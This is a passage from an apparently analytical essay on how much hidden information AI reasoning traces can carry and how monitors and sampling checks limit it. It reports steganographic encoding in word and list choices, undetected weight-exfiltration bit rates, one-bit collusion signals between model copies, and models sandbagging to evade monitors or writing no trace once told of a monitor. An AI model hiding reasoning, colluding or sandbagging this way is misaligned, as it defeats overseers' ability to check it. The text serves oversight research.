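In most of these results, a restriction seems to help because it moves the model into the language it reasons best in for that task, or hurt because it moves the model out of that language. These models learned mainly from English and Chinese text, so Hindi speakers get better answers when the model doesn't reason in Hindi.

The effect on accuracy also depends on how the language is restricted. Blocking tokens forces a model that has learned to switch languages to continue from wording it would not have chosen, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this alone could lower accuracy. DeepSeek's reward let its model adapt during training, and its performance in mathematics didn't drop. A developer who trained a model to keep to Chinese from the start would therefore probably lose less than the 5.6 points.

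For monitors who read English, banning Chinese may barely change the model's answers. When Li and colleagues gave QwQ-32B-Preview the same problems in English, only 0.6% of its answers contained any Chinese. They always took the model's most probable token, so a ban would have changed an answer only if a Chinese token was the most probable at some point. More than 99% of the answers would have stayed the same.

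Restricting a trace to one language makes it easier to read but removes little of its capacity for hidden information. In Chinese, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about once every 217 tokens. Even if the model could place the switches anywhere, their positions could carry at most 0.042 bits per token, the entropy of a yes-or-no choice that is "yes" once in 217 times. That is about 420 bits in a 10,000-token trace, or 3% of the 12,400 bits of entropy estimated for a QwQ-32B trace of that length.

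### Fewer words or fewer choices?

Even a large cut to the vocabulary does little to limit hidden information. Going from 100,000 tokens to 1,000 lowers the maximum only from 16.6 bits per token to about 10 (log₂ 1,000). Ordinary text is already far below that, at roughly 2.5 bits per token for Llama 2 and 1.24 for QwQ-32B. To push the maximum below 2.5 bits, a developer would have to cut the vocabulary to at most five tokens.

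A small vocabulary also makes text longer. If every idea took twice as many tokens to express, the maximum would be 20 bits for each token of the original text, which is more than with the larger vocabulary.

It is more effective to remove free choices, meaning those where several options would serve the reader equally well. Fixed orders, standard examples and templates all do this:

| Choice left to the model | Bits it can carry | Rule that removes it |
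| --- | --- | --- |
| The order of ten items in a list | 21.8 | Alphabetical order |
| An example number from 1 to 100 | 6.6 | The smallest number that works |
| A letter to name a variable | 4.7 | The first unused letter of the alphabet |
| One of eight phrasings for each of 50 steps | 150 | One template for every step |

Requiring alphabetical order would have prevented the holiday packing list from revealing the day of an audit through the order of its items. But the writer could still have sent the message through the choice of items. Ten optional items, each included or left out, can carry ten bits whatever their order, so a task with many arbitrary choices can still hide a lot of information. A rule also helps only if someone can check that it was followed. A program can confirm alphabetical order instantly, but to confirm that a model used the smallest number that works, it has to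 find that number itself.

A format can look strict without limiting the model's choice of words. JSON, for example, is a standard way of storing data in labelled fields, but a model can write its whole trace as free text in a single field called "reasoning" and still produce valid JSON.

A stricter format would give each field a type. In a calculation, one field might name an operation from a short list, another might point to two earlier results, and a third might hold the new result, which a program recomputes. A model that has to add up a restaurant bill in the order of the menu would then have nothing left to choose.

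Harder problems require more freedom in choosing steps. If a model may add or multiply any two of ten earlier results, it has 90 options at each step, or 6.5 bits. A program could reject steps that the final answer doesn't use, but a model searching for a solution has to try things that fail. A template that limits how the model expresses a step therefore harms its problem solving much less than one that limits which step it takes. Much of a trace's entropy is in words that steer the reasoning, so a template that removed most of that entropy would probably also stop the model from solving hard problems.

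### Asking the model to do it

The simplest way to impose a format is to tell the model to use it, but until recently this rarely worked. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of 13 reasoning models. Each task combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding a certain word. The models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Often, a model wrote in its trace that it was breaking the instruction and then continued to break it.

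Larger models complied somewhat better, while longer reasoning reduced compliance. Reinforcement learning also reduced it, by more than a factor of ten in one seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised compliance slightly.

OpenAI considers low compliance with instructions about the trace good for monitoring. A model that can't avoid the word "uncertainty" on request while reasoning about a physics problem will probably also struggle to keep a plan to cheat out of its trace. But low compliance also makes it hard for a developer to impose a format by asking, and a model that can follow such requests is better able to disguise its reasoning.

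An experiment for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how closely the two abilities are linked. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) took a model's ordinary traces, edited them to follow an instruction, and trained four open models on the results. The instructions were harmless: reason in a given language, use only capitals, leave out commas, stay under a word limit, wrap the trace in JSON, or end with a set disclaimer.

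Training on 240 examples of harmless formats improved skills that a model could use to mislead a monitor. Average compliance on OpenAI's tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, and some of the largest gains were on instructions to avoid particular words, which the training examples had not included. One trained model also learned to put the sentence "This reasoning is not suspicious" at both the beginning and the end of its trace, while the original model had put it only at the beginning.

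An average of 8.8% is still low, and Nishimura-Gasparian did not show that the trained models were harder to monitor. He suspects that the training brought out an ability the models already had, since 240 examples are too few to teach much. If so, developers could also bring it out by accident. Compliance rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2, and OpenAI seemed unsure why. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 60.9% on traces of about 1,000 tokens.

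A model can follow the format without reasoning coherently. When Nishimura-Gasparian asked a trained model to write "meow" between words, it did so but stopped reasoning coherently. The training had a mixed effect on accuracy across the tasks.

A developer can avoid teaching this skill by blocking tokens, because the sampling program enforces the rule and the model doesn't have to learn to follow it. Rewarding one fixed language in every trace is probably also safer than training a model to follow any instruction about its trace, because the model learns only one habit. Neither OpenAI nor Nishimura-Gasparian compared these two kinds of training.

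### Always taking the most likely token

The remaining restrictions apply to sampling. The simplest is greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token.

A trace with no randomness can still carry hidden information, and greedy decoding can even make a model's own encoding more effective. Suppose a model writes "so" with 55% probability when a running total is even and 45% when it is odd, and otherwise writes "thus". With ordinary sampling, the word reveals only 0.007 bits about whether the total is even or odd, because the choice is mostly random. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely word, so the model writes "so" after every even total and "thus" after every odd one, and the word reveals one bit.

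DeepSeek found that greedy decoding also made long traces more repetitive and scores less stable from one checkpoint to the next, so the company sampled with some randomness when testing R1.

### Checking the server's choices

Another kind of check keeps the randomness but makes it reproducible. A seed is a number from which a program generates a fixed series of random-looking numbers. To pick a token, the program can give each option a section of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then choose the option whose section contains the next number in the series. If "so" covers 0 to 0.6 and "thus" covers 0.6 to 1, the number 0.73 selects "thus". Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and see that the token should have been "thus".

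Rinberg and colleagues use this to catch a server that hides stolen data in a model's replies. A trusted second server takes a random sample of logged replies and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position. It can process a whole reply in one pass instead of generating it token by token, so checking takes several times less computing time than generating. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

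Honest servers sometimes fail an exact comparison because the rounding of numbers depends on the order of the calculations, which changes with the load on the server. If the random number is 0.6001, a tiny shift in the probabilities can turn "thus" into "so". When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, about 5% of the points in the resulting texts had more than one continuation.

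The checker therefore accepts any token that rounding could plausibly have produced. This gives a limit on hidden information, by the same counting argument that applies to a vocabulary. If the checker would accept |Aₜ| different tokens at position t, a tampered server can hide at most

Σ log₂ |Aₜ|

bits in the reply. Positions with only one acceptable token add nothing. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the limit is 0.02 bits per token, or 200 bits in 10,000 tokens.

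Measured limits are higher, because the checker sometimes has to accept less likely tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues reduced what a server could hide to less than 0.5% of the roughly 16 bits per token that the vocabulary allows, while flagging few honest tokens. That is at most 0.08 bits per token, or 800 bits in 10,000 tokens, about a fifteenth of QwQ-32B's entropy ceiling. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a server that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

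They also prove tighter limits for cases where the recipient doesn't know the seed. One matches the 0.02 bits per token in the example above. Another is supposed to be stronger, but as printed its formula gives 0.86 bits per token for the same values, so it seems to contain a mistake.

All these limits hold only if the server cannot influence the seed. A server that could try eight seeds and choose which reply to send could pass on up to three bits without changing any tokens.

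### Watching for slow leaks

A patient attacker can leak a little information in each reply while staying within normal rounding errors. Combining evidence across replies should expose the leak, but a monitor that repeats an ordinary statistical test after every reply will eventually flag an honest server by chance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) solves this problem with a method that works like a series of bets.

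The monitor starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by:

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the reply contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, and q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one. The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier replies. If q is 0.1 and λ is 5, a suspicious reply multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and any other reply halves it. For an honest server the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

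The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200. A theorem from 1939 guarantees that evidence which doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that level, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for a bad estimate of q brings the lifetime risk of a false alarm to at most 1%. At the bet size in the example, four suspicious replies in a row would set off the alarm.

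The monitor scores a mismatch as more suspicious if the correct token had won by a wide margin, because rounding rarely changes the result in those cases. An attacker who doesn't know the seed can't see these margins. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated such an attacker hiding 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token in the output of four models. The monitor detected every attack, typically within 6 to 14 replies, with no false alarms on honest traffic.

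An attacker who knows the seed can change tokens only where the result was nearly a tie. The monitor then had mixed success over 250 replies:

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Attacks detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models produced three to four times as many honest mismatches as the others, which made it easier for the attacker to hide information. Both send each token through only part of the network, and rounding errors may change which part. This could explain the extra mismatches, but four models are too few to confirm it.

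In the Qwen3-30B-A3B test, the undetected attack hid about 2,100 bits across 250 replies. At that rate, stealing a large model would take an impractically long time, but 2,100 bits is enough to hold eight 256-bit encryption keys.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also ran Rinberg and colleagues' method on the same traffic. The method missed every attack by someone without the seed and raised an alarm on almost every honest stream. The comparison disadvantages the method, because Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how to combine results across tokens, and the test raised an alarm at the first token the method labelled dangerous.

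### A model that passes its own check

These checks detect a server that departs from the model's normal output, but not hidden information that is part of that output. If training has taught a model to signal even totals with "so" and odd totals with "thus", the trusted server runs the same model and produces the same word, so every token matches. Rinberg and colleagues state this limit in a footnote, which excludes leaks that are the model's intended behaviour.

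The figures of 0.02 or 0.08 bits per token therefore limit only what someone can add to a trace after the model has computed its probabilities. They would apply to a thief, or to an AI agent that had taken over the server it runs on. They don't limit the information a model can pass to itself or an accomplice through its own choice of words.

A developer could instead replay the trace on an older version of the model, from before the training that might have taught it a code. Any code learned in that training would show up as mismatches, but so would every improvement in the model's reasoning. Developers have the same trouble telling the two apart when they use a KL penalty.

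## Would a low bit count rule out hidden reasoning?

Suppose a developer did establish that a trace can hide at most C bits from its monitor. The case for safety would then be that a dangerous computation needs more than C bits of written working memory, so the model can't have hidden that computation in the trace.

Schulz and colleagues describe an argument that relies on some tasks being too long for a model to do without writing. If a trace contains no reasoning about such a task, a monitor can infer that the model didn't do it. The inference fails if the model can reason about the task inside text about something else. A low enough C would rule that out without anyone having to guess how the reasoning was encoded, and would keep ruling it out as models became more skilled. But deciding whether C is low enough also requires a value for B, which is at least as hard to establish as C.

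### How much writing does a computation need?

One of the tasks Schulz and colleagues used is a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges the cups, and the model has to say where the ball ends up. Recording one of five positions takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, so a model that records the position after each of 24 moves writes about 56 bits. It never has to remember more than 2.3 bits at a time, but it writes every update in the trace, so a limit on the trace applies to the total.

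The 56-bit figure assumes that the model must write a note after every move. In the experiments, some models could work out the first three or four positions internally. A model that could always work out four moves internally between notes would need only six notes. The table shows how B falls as a model works out more moves internally. The last column gives the trace length needed to hold the notes at 3 bits per kilobyte, the rate from Roger and Greenblatt's paraphrasing tests.

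| Moves between notes | Notes over 24 moves | Hidden bits needed | Trace with enough room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 56 | 4,600 tokens |
| 4 | 6 | 14 | 1,200 tokens |
| 12 | 2 | 4.6 | 390 tokens |
| 24 | 1 | 2.3 | 190 tokens |

B therefore depends on both the model and the task. At that rate, a 10,000-token trace could carry 120 bits, which would be enough for the whole game even if the model had to write after every move.

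Some long tasks may not require a model to write out intermediate steps. For example, a Transformer can in principle compute a running total modulo a small number by working at many token positions in parallel, however many numbers there are. Schulz and colleagues chose the shell game because, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a given Transformer can follow only a limited number of moves without writing out steps. The theory doesn't specify that limit, and they acknowledge that it doesn't establish what a model can do over the ten moves they tested.

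These results don't give a minimum bit count for the computations that worry people most, such as a model planning how to copy itself off a company's servers. Schulz and colleagues consider such planning more complex than their test tasks, so it presumably needs more bits, but they don't estimate how many. Developers can test whether a model fails a task without a trace, but a failure shows only that B is above zero.

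Researchers can also count the tokens a model normally uses. For one test, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) selected mathematics problems on which the model uses between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. But in a normal trace, a model restates the question, repeats itself and follows dead ends. With little room, it might need only a few intermediate results.

### What a few bits can do

Some harmful behaviour needs almost no working memory. Suppose two copies of a model have learned that a certain phrase means "nobody is checking this one". That signal takes one bit, so any limit of one bit or more allows it. Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 plans that both copies already know.

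A new plan takes many more bits. At the entropy rate Roger and Greenblatt measured for Llama 2, a plan of 200 words, or about 1,200 bytes, contains roughly 730 bits. Hiding it at 3 bits per kilobyte would take a trace of about 61,000 tokens. A realistic limit could therefore exclude long hidden plans from most traces but still allow a signal that triggers a plan the model had worked out elsewhere.

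Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, also takes very little hidden reasoning. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the traces caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. A model that can identify the right answer can choose a wrong one without further calculation, so a limit on hidden bits would do little to prevent sandbagging.

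A model can also misuse information it writes down openly. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on Astra's release in September 2026, compares the trace to a revolutionary's notebook, which is useful for train times and prices even if the police read it. Suppose a company asks an agent to reorganize its backups. The agent has to list when each backup runs, and it could use the same list to choose the best moment to delete the backups. The list contains no hidden bits, because every entry is legible and is part of the assigned task.

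The commentary makes this point against OpenAI's suggestion that evasion may be largely limited to tasks a model can do without a reasoning trace. The point applies equally to a capacity limit, which restricts only the reasoning a model would have to hide.

### Room without the skill to use it

So far, models have failed at steganographic reasoning long before reaching the limit on how much information their text could hide. Schulz and colleagues switched off their models' normal traces and had the models answer an ordinary question while keeping track of something else in the same text. For comparison, they also tested steganographic messaging, in which the prompt supplied the values to hide, and encoded reasoning that wasn't disguised.

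One experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to hide five yes-or-no values (five bits). The model learned to hide values it was given almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. When it had to work out the values as it wrote, it still got only 69% right after 760 steps, and was close to guessing from the third value on. Both versions of the task used the same kind of visible text, the same hiding method and the same number of bits, so a lack of room in the text can't explain the failure.

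Reinforcement learning can fail because a model never happens to try the right behaviour, so Schulz and colleagues also trained six models on finished examples. The models had between 30 billion and 975 billion parameters, and the experiment covered 11 combinations of model and task.

| Behaviour | Training steps to reach 95% accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Encoded reasoning | At most 200 |
| Steganographic messaging | 300 to 2,100 |
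| Steganographic reasoning | 900 to 10,200 in six combinations; not reached in the other five |

Where models did learn steganographic reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging.

Karpov's *NEST* study came to a similar conclusion by prompting models without training them. He gave five models arithmetic, algebra and maze problems that they could solve with a trace but usually not without one. The models had to solve each problem inside an answer to an unrelated question. They succeeded undetected in at most 11% of attempts on any type of problem, and most combinations of model and problem type had no successes.

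As a control, Karpov had the models write 400 full stops before answering. With the full stops, Claude Opus 4.6 solved every problem it had solved covertly and 128 more.

The models did much better when Karpov gave them the digits to hide. Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight digits correctly every time. He concludes that the models were limited by having to reason and hide digits at the same time, "not raw channel capacity". The hiding test is weaker evidence about capacity than it appears, because the sequences were regular, like 1 to 8, and accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. But the five-bit experiment supports the same conclusion without this problem.

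Schulz and colleagues suggest that the model has to do too much in a single pass. It must read back the last hidden value, update it, hide the result and continue the visible answer. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the one case where models learned the skill easily. The visible task in that case was a packing puzzle in which the model tries several combinations of items. Any combination is an acceptable attempt, so choosing one takes little work on the visible task.

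GPT-5.5 used this puzzle as cover to track 24 yes-or-no updates after seeing only instructions and examples, while the eight other models failed. It gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer immediately. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to track nine updates within about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, that model stayed at chance, but one about 11 times larger reached 100% by step 30. The prompt still explained the hiding method, so the larger model didn't have to invent one.

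The researchers changed one value partway through the trained models' hidden notes to check that the models used them. Most of the models that had learned the skill carried the error into later values, which suggests that they were reading the notes. Two others wrote values that fitted neither the original sequence nor the altered one.

GPT-5.5's 24 updates take only 24 bits, which would fit into eight kilobytes of text at 3 bits per kilobyte. A limit of 3 bits per kilobyte would therefore have ruled out the clearest success so far only if the text was shorter than eight kilobytes. Schulz and colleagues point out that working agents' transcripts are full of similar arbitrary choices, such as variable names.

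OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could reason steganographically by asking it to solve mathematics problems during programming tasks and hide the answers in its code. The model solved the problems, but a monitor that saw both its trace and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that the model can't reason this way. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the monitor knew to look for irrelevant mathematics, and guesses that the model could learn the skill if training rewarded gradual progress towards it.

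The current margin of safety thus seems to come mainly from models' lack of skill at hiding reasoning, which training could change without increasing the number of bits available. Schulz and colleagues tested the most capable models only by prompting, the weakest of their methods. Within each kind of experiment, the more capable models were the ones that learned to reason steganographically. To guard against improving skill, a capacity limit would have to be low enough to stop a model that used the available bits efficiently. For tasks like the packing example, that means fewer than about 24 bits over the whole text.

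### Reasoning that never enters the text

Even a limit of zero bits would let a model compute internally. Karpov selected problems that Claude Opus 4.6 failed when answering immediately, and the model often answered them correctly after writing 400 full stops, which carry no information. Some of these successes may have been luck on a second attempt. But extra tokens also give a Transformer more positions at which to compute, and later positions can use the internal activations at earlier ones as well as the words. A limit on the text restricts only results that must pass through a written token to get back to the early layers.

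In its November 2026 study, OpenAI attributed better reasoning without a written trace partly to lower perplexity in the base model, which means it predicts new text better, and partly to some changes in architecture.

The researchers also measured how well models can control what they write in their traces. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control, although OpenAI's March tests found that reinforcement learning reduced it. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

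Lowering perplexity is the main goal of pretraining. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the logarithm of perplexity on the company's main test set fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the link and calls on all leading developers to publish both perplexity and how well their models perform without a reasoning trace.

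This progress could make a capacity estimate look better. A well-calibrated base model is about as uncertain about its own text as about similar human text, so the fall from 0.99 to 0.8 would lower the entropy ceiling on its text by about a fifth. The trace could then carry fewer hidden bits, even though the model would be doing more of its reasoning unseen.

Architecture can add unwritten reasoning more directly. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI used a technique called recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra. It sends information from a later layer back to an earlier one, to pass through the same layers again before the model writes a token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200. Recurrent depth also weakens the argument that long reasoning has to go through the trace,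 because a result can reach an early layer without being written down.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes other designs that go further, some by compressing earlier text into an internal memory and others by producing text through diffusion. It also argues that models would probably abandon written reasoning completely only under strong training pressure, because pretraining makes natural language such an effective way to reason.

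How much recurrent depth contributed to GPT-6 Astra's abilities is disputed. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said that the depth of computation in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability mainly to greater intelligence. But the model's performance without a written trace rose sharply. According to the system card, AISI estimated its unwritten mathematics at 30.9 minutes of a strong student's time, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. 凤凰网 reported somewhat higher figures for both models.

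*Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general gains in capability would have produced only five to nine minutes. AISI warned that the result may be too high if the test problems appeared in the training data.

The capacity argument depends less on the cause than on the effect on B. Each additional step a model can do internally is one it doesn't have to write, as in the lower rows of the shell-game table. In another of its tests, OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its trace. The model wrote much less than usual, and some of its successful attacks had no trace at all, even at the highest reasoning setting. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack.
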